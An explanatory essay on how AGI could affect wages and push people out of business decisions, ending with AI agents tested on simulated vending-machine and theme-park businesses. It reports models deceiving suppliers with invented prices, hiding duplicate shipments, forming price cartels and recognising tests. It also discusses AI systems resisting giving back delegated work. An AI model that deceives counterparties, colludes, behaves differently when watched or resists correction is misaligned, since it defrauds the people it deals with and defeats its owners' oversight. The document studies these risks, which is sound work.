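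Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the price of compute caps the price of human work. A firm won't pay a grid repairer more than it would pay for the compute that could replace her. Suppose an hour of her work takes 1,000 units of compute to replicate. If compute becomes so plentiful that a unit earns only 2 cents elsewhere, her hour is worth $20. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because in the model an extra unit of compute always produces something of value. A person who can do several tasks earns most from the one that takes the most compute to replicate.

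Wages for supplementary work have the same ceiling. A hotel might keep its human receptionist forever because the compute needed to replace her is worth more elsewhere. But if her pay rose above the cost of that compute, the hotel would replace her. In *Discussion*, the paper's discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, since fans care about human struggle. Restrepo answers in his conference slides that even an art form everyone valued without limit would give rising wages to only a few people.

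The labour share then falls by simple arithmetic. If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

output = value of a unit of compute × (total compute + compute needed to replicate all human work).

Suppose that replicating everyone's work would take 100 units of compute. Workers receive half of all income when the economy has 100 units, 10% when it has 900, and 1% when it has 9,900, although total wages are the same in all three cases.

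Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replicating a person's work took as much computation as the brain does, matching 8 billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' current capacity. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach that level in 16 to 23 years, and the labour share would then still be about a half.

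But AI may need much less computation than a brain for some work. Bara (2025) estimates in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second to reason, while a robot needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ to handle objects or find its way around. If these estimates are right, office workers' share of income could shrink much sooner than plumbers'.

### When compute is scarce

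For the transition, Restrepo assumes that all work is a bottleneck and that more of one kind of work makes the other kinds more valuable. He considers two extreme cases. In the gradual one, the methods already exist but firms can't yet afford the compute.

The buyer at the cleaning-supplies wholesaler might have three tasks: forecasting sales, writing orders and negotiating with suppliers. Suppose AI can do all three, and forecasting needs the least compute. Firms start to use AI for forecasting when it costs the same as a buyer's time. As compute gets cheaper, buyers' pay slips for a while, and buyers gradually move to ordering and negotiating. Once no buyers do forecasting, their pay stops tracking the price of compute and rises again, because the growing economy needs more ordering and negotiating. The same happens when AI takes over ordering.

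Negotiating is automated last because it takes the most compute. From then on, buyers earn exactly what it would cost to replicate their work with AI. In this transition, wages for each skill fall at times, but total wages rise throughout.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar dip in wages when they treat compute as a special kind of capital that takes time to build. Wages fall as new data centres replace people in some tasks, then recover once all the displaced workers have moved to other work.

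### When the method is missing

In the sudden case, compute is plentiful, and people do each task only until someone finds an AI method that works. Once there is a way to automate forecasting, every firm adopts it immediately, and the number of buyers who forecast drops at once.

When AI takes over one of a skill's tasks, such as forecasting, the pay of workers with that skill can jump in either direction. Displaced forecasters crowd into ordering and negotiating, which lowers pay there, but the extra output makes those tasks more valuable, which raises it. If AI forecasts only slightly more cheaply than people did, pay is likely to fall. Pay always falls when AI takes over a skill's last task, because the workers have no remaining tasks to move to. Until then, they earn a premium because only they can do something the economy badly needs. Total wages can also fall suddenly on this path.

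Immediate adoption is a strong assumption. If firms took years to switch, even a sudden breakthrough could reach wages gradually.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the sudden case. He points to construction workers on data-centre projects, who earn about 32% more than those on other projects. That gap could be a premium for work that AI can't do, but a building boom would also produce it. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two cases, in which automating some tasks requires better AI and automating others requires cheaper compute. Both could happen within one occupation. For example, a translator might lose written work to a new model this year and live interpreting to cheaper chips five years later.

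### From $80 an hour to $20

In this example, a skill earns $80 an hour as long as AI can't do its last task, and the compute needed to replicate an hour of the work eventually costs $20. On the gradual path, the method is known from the start, but the compute costs $160 at first and halves in cost every two years until it reaches $20. On the sudden path, $20 of compute would be enough from the start, but nobody finds the method until between years 4 and 5.

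| Year | Gradual path: compute cost of an hour | Gradual path: wage | Sudden path: wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 3 | $57 | $57 | $80 |
| 4 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| 5 | $28 | $28 | $20 |
| 6 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, pay falls from $160,000 to $40,000 in both transitions. With these dates, workers in the gradual transition earn less in years 3 and 4 than workers in the sudden one, but they have the advantage of warning. They can see the price of compute fall for two years before their pay starts to fall, and they then have four more years before pay reaches its lowest point.

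That warning is most useful while workers can still move to other tasks that use their skill. When the last of those tasks is automated, they have none left to move to, and in the model they can't learn a new skill. Real workers can, so a few years' notice could help a thirty-year-old a lot and a sixty-year-old less.

The table simplifies the sudden path. A new use for compute can raise the price of compute, so the wage might fall to $25 first and then decline gradually. In the model, everybody also keeps working at the lower wage, but employers rarely cut pay by three-quarters overnight, and many would probably lay people off instead.

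### The no-AI zone

Restrepo's claim that workers gain as a group rests on a short proof. Suppose average pay in the AI economy were $30 an hour, and the same people used to earn $40 without AI. If 1,000 workers with a typical mix of skills moved to a zone where they produced things the old way, they would make $40,000 worth of goods an hour. The rest of the economy would lose only the $30,000 they had been adding, so total output would rise. But firms in a competitive market have already arranged production to get the most output, so no such gain can exist, and average pay must be at least $40.

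The proof is about the average wage, so the wage for one skill could still fall from $80 to $20 while others rise. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) had earlier reached the related result that new technology raises average wages if investment goods such as machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods.

The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that the world is already partly automated, and that it's unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's economy to full automation. A no-AI zone that matched Restrepo's starting point would have no spreadsheets or stock-control software, so its wages would be well below today's. The proof shows only that wages wouldn't fall below that lower level. They could still fall a long way from where they are now, particularly if AI takes over the most expert part of people's jobs,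 which Thompson and colleagues say has tended to lower wages in the past.

### Land, energy and tools

The proof also fails, as Restrepo acknowledges, if production needs another scarce input, such as land. Suppose a farm worker grows $50 worth of food a day on one hectare, with $40 going to her and $10 to the landowner. If a company offers the landowner $45 a day to cover the hectare with solar panels for a data centre, the most she can earn there is $5. A no-AI zone would have to outbid such companies for its land.

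Restrepo replies that AGI should help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, which would limit the damage. Restrepo also argues that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and scarce resources would still rise. In the example, the worker and the landowner still get $50 between them, though this doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

A shortage of ordinary equipment can also lower wages. In an earlier essay on full automation and wages, Trammell describes an economy with two ways of producing things, one with machines alone and one with people and their tools. As the machine-only method improves, investors move their capital into it, and people have fewer tools to work with. If labour and tools matter equally in the human method, each doubling of the machine-only method's productivity leaves workers with a quarter of the tools and half the pay. This happens under constant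 returns to scale. It doesn't happen in Restrepo's model, which includes only people and compute, not tools. Acemoglu (2024) makes the broader point that the textbook rule "more capital raises wages" holds only if firms don't change their techniques in response to the capital.

Researchers disagree about how much land and energy will matter. Trammell notes that natural resources now receive a small share of income, so their scarcity should have little effect unless the economy changes a great deal. Barnett thinks the economy will eventually change that much. He expects faster innovation to keep wages up for many years after AGI, but once innovation reaches its physical limits, AI systems and people would compete for a fixed stock of land and energy. If an AI system can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs to stay alive, wages could fall below the cost of food, though people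 could still live on dividends or state payments. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling that low at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, but he calls these figures guesses, and they don't come from his equations.

### If compute stops growing, or a physical job resists

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving quickly for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they contributed a 22,000-fold gain to language models, compared with a 45-fold gain from better hardware. But algorithms have limits too. If compute levelled off, the economy could stay partly automated for a very long time, with people still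 doing some of the bottleneck work.

In Bara's version of Restrepo's model, cognitive work needs little compute and physical work needs a great deal. The labour share of income stays above zero in the long run if compute stops growing, or if AI can never do some essential physical task. If the task is just very expensive to automate, the share still falls to zero, but later. In his numerical example, the share falls from 100% to half after about 12 years, when AI can do the cognitive work, and to zero by year 100, when AI can do the physical work too.

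The dates mean little because the example has only half a million full-time workers and its compute grows by 22% a year. The figure of one half comes from Bara's choice of an elasticity of 1 between cognitive and physical work. With an elasticity below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, workers who kept an essential task would eventually receive nearly all income. So much depends on whether there is an essential physical job that AI can never do, and a long delay in robotics would not show whether such a job exists.

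### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The table applies their formula to their starting capital stock and holds that stock fixed as machines become able to do more tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
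|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 99% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91% |
| 60% | 2.10 | 1.41 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages almost triple at first, because automation raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages then fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks. Once machines do more than 82% of tasks, some people have to compete with them directly, which lowers everyone's wage to what a machine earns. This final wage equals the wage with no automation, so the collapse doesn't contradict Restrepo's proof. The model starts near the peak, when machines do 61% of tasks and the wage is 1.40, and the wage falls 64% from there.

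The labour share falls all the way down the table, even while wages are rising. This has probably happened in real economies. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They find that the share was still above the level that maximises wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. Below that level, a further fall would reduce wages.

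The labour share in the table falls because machines take over new tasks. Adding AI in other ways can raise it. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, and raises it if the elasticity is below 1.

People would respond to automation by investing more, and in Korinek and Suh's model, extra capital raises wages. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

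| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

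The outcome for wages depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as automation isn't too fast. Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the human brain has finite computing power.

With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. The rates in Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, 1.7% for private business and 4% for the computer industry, are well below both thresholds. But the thresholds depend on how fast the economy could grow on capital alone, which with Korinek and Suh's numbers is a very high 18% a year. If it were 6%, the thresholds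 would be 3% and 6%, and the computer industry's rate would already be fast enough to slow wage growth.

The prediction that wages would collapse is more secure than the prediction of how far they would fall. Trammell argues that economic theory doesn't determine where wages settle once machines can fully replace people, and that Korinek and Suh could have got almost any level by setting up the calculation differently. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the setup they chose.

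Scarce resources can also lower wages, even if there are always tasks that only people can do. When Korinek and Suh assign 10% of income to a fixed resource such as minerals in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. Automated research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises what both people and machines can produce. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together.

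People could also choose to keep some tasks for themselves. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do every task. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would wait until year 14 to slow automation. The country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

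## Why competition pushes people out of business decisions

Growth and wage models treat a business decision as one more task, which passes to a machine once the machine is cheaper. They don't explain why an owner would let the machine act without approval. The usual explanation is that firms that keep people involved in decisions lose business to competitors that don't. If that is right, people could lose control of business decisions even if nobody wants that. The support for this explanation is mostly stories and theory, with few measurements so far.

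### From a battery company to a "production web"

The argument in its present form goes back to *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve people's lives, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each replacement raises profit, so an ordinary board could approve every one. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but hardly any of it serves a human purpose.

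Alexander also raised the obvious objection that every company ultimately depends on human investors and customers. The first companies sold to people and later ones sold to those companies, so each link should trace back to something a person wants. He could see this failing only by accident. A company that buys steel to make mining robots and another that buys mining robots to produce steel might keep each other in business with no outside customer. Small errors could also compound along a supply chain, so that if each of a hundred firms served the next one's wishes 99% faithfully, only 37% of the original purpose would survive. Alexander didn't know whether either could happen on a large scale. He didn't expect such an economy to arise at all, because he thought superintelligent AI would come first.

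In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano explains why automated firms might drift away from what people want without any accident. Trial and error, the basis of machine learning, works best on goals that are easy to measure, and it is easier to raise customers' reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Profit is an easy measure of what a company does for its customers, and a fair one as long as most ways of making money involve selling people things they want. As AI searches through more strategies, it will find more that raise profit in other ways, such as manipulating customers or capturing regulators. People can keep correcting the measures and banning the worst abuses until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. This weakens Alexander's reassurance about investors, because they might own everything and still rely on AI advisers to tell them what their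 companies were doing.

Competition is central to Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software firms sell a "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a self-sufficient "production web".

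Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of losing the web's business. Both versions end the same way as the first. He describes competition as a control loop that removes slow producers, whoever they are, so stopping one company or fixing one product would change little. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off soon catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than one person's.

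Critch's stories end in human extinction, but competition alone doesn't lead to that outcome. An automated firm that faithfully served its shareholders would be as fast as the firms in his stories and have as few human managers. People come to harm only if the firms also pursue something their owners don't want, and explaining that requires Christiano's point about measurement or something like it. Critch also notes that competition differs between industries and that companies in some industries have competed to raise safety standards.

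People also disagree about whether a slow drift could last. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argues that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, he argues, they would soon lose nearly all control. Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano said he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His post describes what would happen if they didn't.

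### Speed and cost

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to hand work and decisions to AI: competitive pressure, AI's ability to scale, gaps in regulation, and falling investment in human skills. They argue that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply and the use of resources, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight will be at a competitive disadvantage.

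Speed is mainly a reason to let AI make decisions, rather than only prepare them. If a wholesaler's AI writes an order in two seconds but must wait for the buyer to arrive at nine and approve it, the firm is still as slow as she is. When a supplier's AI offers 500 cases of floor cleaner at a discount to the first taker, that wholesaler will probably miss them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the process reinforces itself, because once some firms work at AI speed, others need AI to keep up.

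But deciding faster helps a business only if prices could change or a rival could act in the meantime. A hotel that reorders soap once a month gains nothing from being able to decide at 3 a.m., and the decision to open a second warehouse can wait until the owner is back from holiday. If speed were AI's only advantage, people would keep many of the large decisions that can be made slowly.

Cost affects slow decisions as well. A manager who earns $50 an hour and reviews 400 proposals a day, spending 72 seconds on each, costs $1 a proposal. If the AI produces each proposal for 5 cents, her approval makes up 95% of the cost of the decision, and an owner looking for savings will notice. Alexander made a similar point about investing. Hedge fund managers grow rich on their fees, so an automated fund that charged none would have an advantage even if it picked investments no better than they did.

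### Copying a successful firm

A good buyer takes years to train, and a firm can't copy one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the compute, retrain it quickly and run it day and night, which gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way.

Dwarkesh Patel, who developed his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that such a firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that worked well together, and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review code, answer customers and handle negotiations. A central copy would absorb what they learned, whereas a human chief executive has to work from filtered reports and dashboards.

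Patel borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why a few superbly run companies haven't taken over every industry. Branwen's answer is that companies can't reproduce. Their habits and know-how are in their staff, and a new division with new staff isn't a copy of the old one. But the owner of an AI-run wholesaler could open the same business in 50 cities, with every habit that made the first one profitable. Nobody would have to persuade existing managers to give up their authority, because firms that had never had human managers could outgrow those that did.

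Patel is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right, and he describes its limits. A very large firm could drift away from what its customers want, so it would still need profits and losses to correct its plans. Copying a loyal manager would end most conflicts of interest inside the firm, but a worse one would arise between AI managers who knew everything about the business and shareholders who knew almost nothing. Copies would also share faults, so if the wholesaler's AI forgot a public holiday, all 50 warehouses run by its copies would run short of stock.

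### Rules that apply to people

Employment rules give firms a reason to choose AI over people, because employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for their human staff. Suppose a scheduler earns $50,000 a year, and payroll taxes and other obligations add $5,000. An AI that does her job for $52,000 costs more than her wage, but the firm still saves $3,000 by switching. A wholesaler that uses AI still has to obey the laws on product safety and fair competition, so Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they say that AI operates in a regulatory vacuum.

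A government could correct this by taxing labour less or AI more, which is simpler than making people faster or AI harder to copy. But competition between countries is an obstacle. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, and stricter countries either loosen theirs too or fall behind. Christiano likewise expects a country that slows automation to fall behind economically and militarily. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai suggests that AI-managed companies could merge with very low coordination costs, and that a country might let one AI control its whole economy to gain an edge over the others.

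These are predictions about governments, which don't always give way to competitive pressure. Rich countries have kept minimum wages and safety rules for decades while their firms competed with cheaper producers abroad. This pressure would be stronger if automated economies grew several times faster than others, which would depend on how long bottlenecks lasted.

### When checking costs more than doing

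Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around the cost of verification. In the model, a firm automates a task if AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It has someone check the AI's work only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on safety for that task. The two costs are

cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ effective compute

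cost of checking = wage × time until the result is known ÷ checker's experience

Effective compute includes AI developers' accumulated knowledge as well as their chips. A result may be known within milliseconds, as with an error in a computer program, or only after years, as with an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because somebody has to answer for the outcome throughout. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out.

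Suppose a person does a task for $50 and AI would cost $80, so the person keeps the job. Then effective compute doubles and the AI's cost falls to $40. The firm automates the task, but checking the AI's work still costs $40 and the firm's verification budget is $30, so nobody checks it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "runaway risk zone", where AI is cheap enough to use but too expensive to verify. They think the cost of checking also explains which AI products caught on first, because people can judge a picture, a chat reply or a few lines of code in seconds.

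Hiring better checkers may not help. If a senior specialist works twice as fast as a junior colleague but charges three times as much an hour, each check costs 50% more.

A second AI could do the checking, but it will catch fewer errors if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose the first AI makes errors in 1% of cases and the second catches 90% of them. Errors then get through in 0.1% of cases if the two fail independently, but in 0.55% if they share a blind spot that covers half the errors. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be common among systems built in similar ways, and they warn that a firm would see fewer reported errors and become too confident. The Gradient Institute describes the same danger in groups of AI agents, where a human supervisor sees the agents agree when they are all making the same mistake.

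AI can safely do far more where a mechanical test can show whether its answer is right. Catalini and colleagues cite mathematical proofs and protein structures, which are much easier to check than to find. Many business decisions fall between these and decisions that can't be checked at all. The wholesaler finds out within weeks whether it ordered too little floor cleaner, but it may never learn which job applicant it should have hired.

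Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap between what AI can do and what people can check is bound to widen, because compute grows through industrial production and human experience doesn't. They don't estimate how fast either grows, so their model doesn't establish how fast the gap will widen. In their equations, the gap can narrow if better monitoring tools let people see sooner what an AI has done.

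### A review that costs $4

A firm can gain by leaving AI unchecked even when errors are expensive, if others bear enough of the cost. Suppose the wholesaler's AI makes a wrong decision 1% of the time, such as sending a hotel a chemical that damages its floor. Each error costs $800. The wholesaler pays $300 for the refund and a new delivery, and the hotel bears the other $500. Human review costs $4 per decision and catches 90% of errors.

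Saving to the firm: 1% × 90% × $300 = $2.70 per decision

Saving to society: 1% × 90% × $800 = $7.20 per decision

The firm gains $1.30 per decision by dropping the review, although society would gain $3.20 per decision by keeping it. At 400 decisions a day and 250 working days a year, the firm gains $130,000 a year. A monopoly might drop the review too, but it could afford to keep it if its owner wanted to. An owner with competitors would have to cover that amount every year while the competitors cut their prices.

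Fairly small changes reverse the firm's choice.

| Change | Value of review to the firm | Cost of review | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.70 | $4 | Drop it |
| The firm is liable for the full $800 | $7.20 | $4 | Keep it |
| Better tools make review cheaper | $2.70 | $2 | Keep it |
| The hotel pays $2 more for a reviewed order | $4.70 | $4 | Keep it |
| The reviewer also finds improvements worth $2 per decision | $4.70 | $4 | Keep it |

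The review pays for itself once the firm bears more than about $444 of the loss from each error, so liability doesn't have to cover the whole loss. In Catalini and colleagues' model, too, a firm spends more on checking when it faces more liability or uses more AI agents, and less when the AI is more reliable.

Customers may solve the problem by paying for the review, without any change in the law. The review saves the hotel $4.50 per order on average, and the wholesaler needs only $1.30 extra to keep it, so both gain from any extra charge between those amounts. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on trusted results and to pay for tamper-proof records of how they reached a decision. But if the hotel can't tell which wholesalers really review their orders, careless sellers will undercut careful ones. And if the $500 loss fell on someone who never dealt with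 the wholesaler, such as a neighbour whose drains the chemical damaged, no customer would have a reason to pay for the review.

Insurers might demand checks as well, and Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will sell insured results instead of software. But an insurer that covers only the firm's $300 loss saves $2.70 in claims from each review, so it has no reason to insist on one that costs $4. It would insist if the law made the firm liable for the full $800. Compulsory insurance could do more about rare disasters, which would bankrupt a small firm long before it had paid for the damage.

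The last row of the table is the most favourable to human managers, because it gives the firm a selfish reason to keep them. A reviewer who knows the hotels may notice that one of them is about to renovate and will need different products. Owners could easily undervalue this, because the accounts show her salary but not the sales the firm would miss without her. Her knowledge will protect her job only as long as she notices things that the AI misses.

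The choice also depends on the AI's error rate. With the other numbers unchanged, review pays for the firm if the error rate is above 1.48%, and for society if it is above 0.56%. As AI improves, the firm therefore drops the review too early. Once the error rate falls below 0.56%, the review costs both the firm and society more than it saves, so removing the reviewer is no longer a market failure.

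A firm can also review only some decisions. Suppose the AI can flag the tenth of its decisions that contains 60% of the errors. Reviewing a flagged decision saves the firm $16.20, so it will pay the $4 that a review costs. Reviewing any other decision saves society only $3.20, which is less than the review costs. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of sampling because people can't read everything that AI produces. It aligns the firm's interest with society's, but people still stop seeing nine out of ten decisions.

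The errors in this example are small, separate and quick to show up, so it understates the problem as Catalini and colleagues see it. They worry more about errors that stay hidden for years and then cause damage at the same time. AI-written code might pass every test and still contain a security hole that thousands of companies share. No firm could estimate the cost of that error in advance, and others would bear most of the loss.

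### Fewer people who can check

Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall before AI can do the work. Students who think AI will soon handle purchasing have little reason to study it, and wholesalers who think so have little reason to take on trainees. Firms then have fewer skilled people to hire and need AI more, which seems to confirm the forecast.

Catalini and colleagues add that people learn to check work by first doing it. A senior buyer can spot a strange order because she placed thousands of ordinary ones when she was young. If AI takes over the junior work, the supply of future checkers shrinks, an effect they call the "missing junior loop". In their model, experience settles in the long run at

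experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience is lost

If AI takes over 80% of the routine work and nothing replaces that practice, people's experience eventually falls by 80%. Checking then costs five times as much, so the $4 review costs $20.

This would happen slowly, because today's experts are still at work. If retirement and forgetting reduced experience by 5% a year, the review would cost about $5.80 after ten years and $8.10 after twenty. After about 16 years it would cost more than the $7.20 it saved, and even society would be better off without it. If a government waited until then to make firms fully liable, they would still prefer not to check.

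Experts may speed up their own replacement, because each correction they are paid to make to an AI's work becomes training data that helps the AI work without them. Experts as a group might do better to refuse, but any expert who refuses alone loses the fee, and a colleague makes the correction anyway.

As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite falling employment among young workers in jobs that AI can do, and Matthew Beane's study of robotic surgery, in which trainees had to learn essential skills unofficially. Both fit the theory, but neither shows that a profession has run short of competent checkers.

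Simulated practice could replace the training that people used to get from junior work. AI could take a trainee buyer through a hundred simulated bad weeks in a month and explain each one, and she might learn faster than her predecessors did. But firms may be reluctant to pay for this. Junior work earned the firm money, whereas simulated practice earns nothing, and a competitor can hire the trainee once she is good. Catalini and colleagues also concede that AI can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly, so simulated practice would help least with the unfamiliar cases for which firms most need a person.

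The loss of skills makes delegation hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an economy run by AI to an electricity grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous disruption, and expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again. Christiano described a more extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and have no other way to get it done. AI systems would then be doing almost all the work in the world, and they would resist giving it back. His case depends on that resistance, but the loss of skills would be a problem even with perfectly obedient AI systems.

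## Tests of AI systems running businesses

Competition can push people out of business decisions only if AI makes those decisions well enough for a firm to survive. Since 2025, researchers and a few companies have tested this by giving AI agents businesses to run and measuring how much money they make or lose. The best agents now make a steady profit from a simulated vending machine. Most agents that started businesses from scratch with real money have lost some of it. In the strongest result so far, an online business that an AI company bought more than doubled its monthly revenue within a quarter. Every real-money trial still needed people, at least to open accounts, carry boxes or stop the agent.

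### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave when they run organisations. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week.

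Some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The model gets no human help and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages to complete a full year. Its score is the bank balance on the last day.

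The table gives average scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
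| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That is four times Astra's balance, but no person has earned it in the simulation. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

Because AI can cost far less than a human manager, it could displace mediocre managers long before it matches the best ones. A year with Astra costs $810 in model fees. An owner would do better to hire a manager who really could make $63,000 for the business, as long as she cost less than about $48,000 a year. But a manager who did only as well as Astra would have to work for $810 a year to compete with it.

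A stronger model doesn't always run a better business. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available, came only twelfth in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable recognised the test and remembered details of the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

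Fable might do better with real customers, whom it would have less reason to doubt. But its suspicion is also a problem for testing a model's honesty in simulations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work.

### Profits from lying

Several models raised their scores by deceiving suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. In another, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's charges. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

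GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have seen three competent buyers. Christiano warned that profit has this weakness as a measure of what a company does for people. Dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, though, because Astra earned one and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

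In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three made less than they did alone, and Sol made 27% less. Competition doesn't always lower earnings, because models can agree to keep prices up. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. These games test how AI managers treat one another, but not whether they would take business from a human, because no human competes in them.

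### A simulated theme park

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company that wants to automate whole businesses, built a simulation that requires more planning. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a park on a 20-by-20 grid. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or choosing what to research. During the day, guests get hungry, run out of money and avoid long walks. Easy games last 50 days and medium games last 100. In medium games, the player must also research better rides, shops and staff before using them. The score is the park's final value, which consists mostly of its cash and the resale value of its rides and shops.

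GPT-5, the best model tested, reached 8.8% of the human score in easy games and 4.4% in medium ones. After 100 days of practice, it reached 6.5% in medium games but did no better in easy ones. People made more money in longer games than in shorter ones, whereas most models fell further behind.

The models often failed to connect one decision with the next. Models other than GPT-5 researched an expensive roller coaster in 14 games but didn't build it in 13 of them. Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40% of their turns. The models also chose poor sites for their rides. A simple rule that kept the park compact and put rides near water improved their results.

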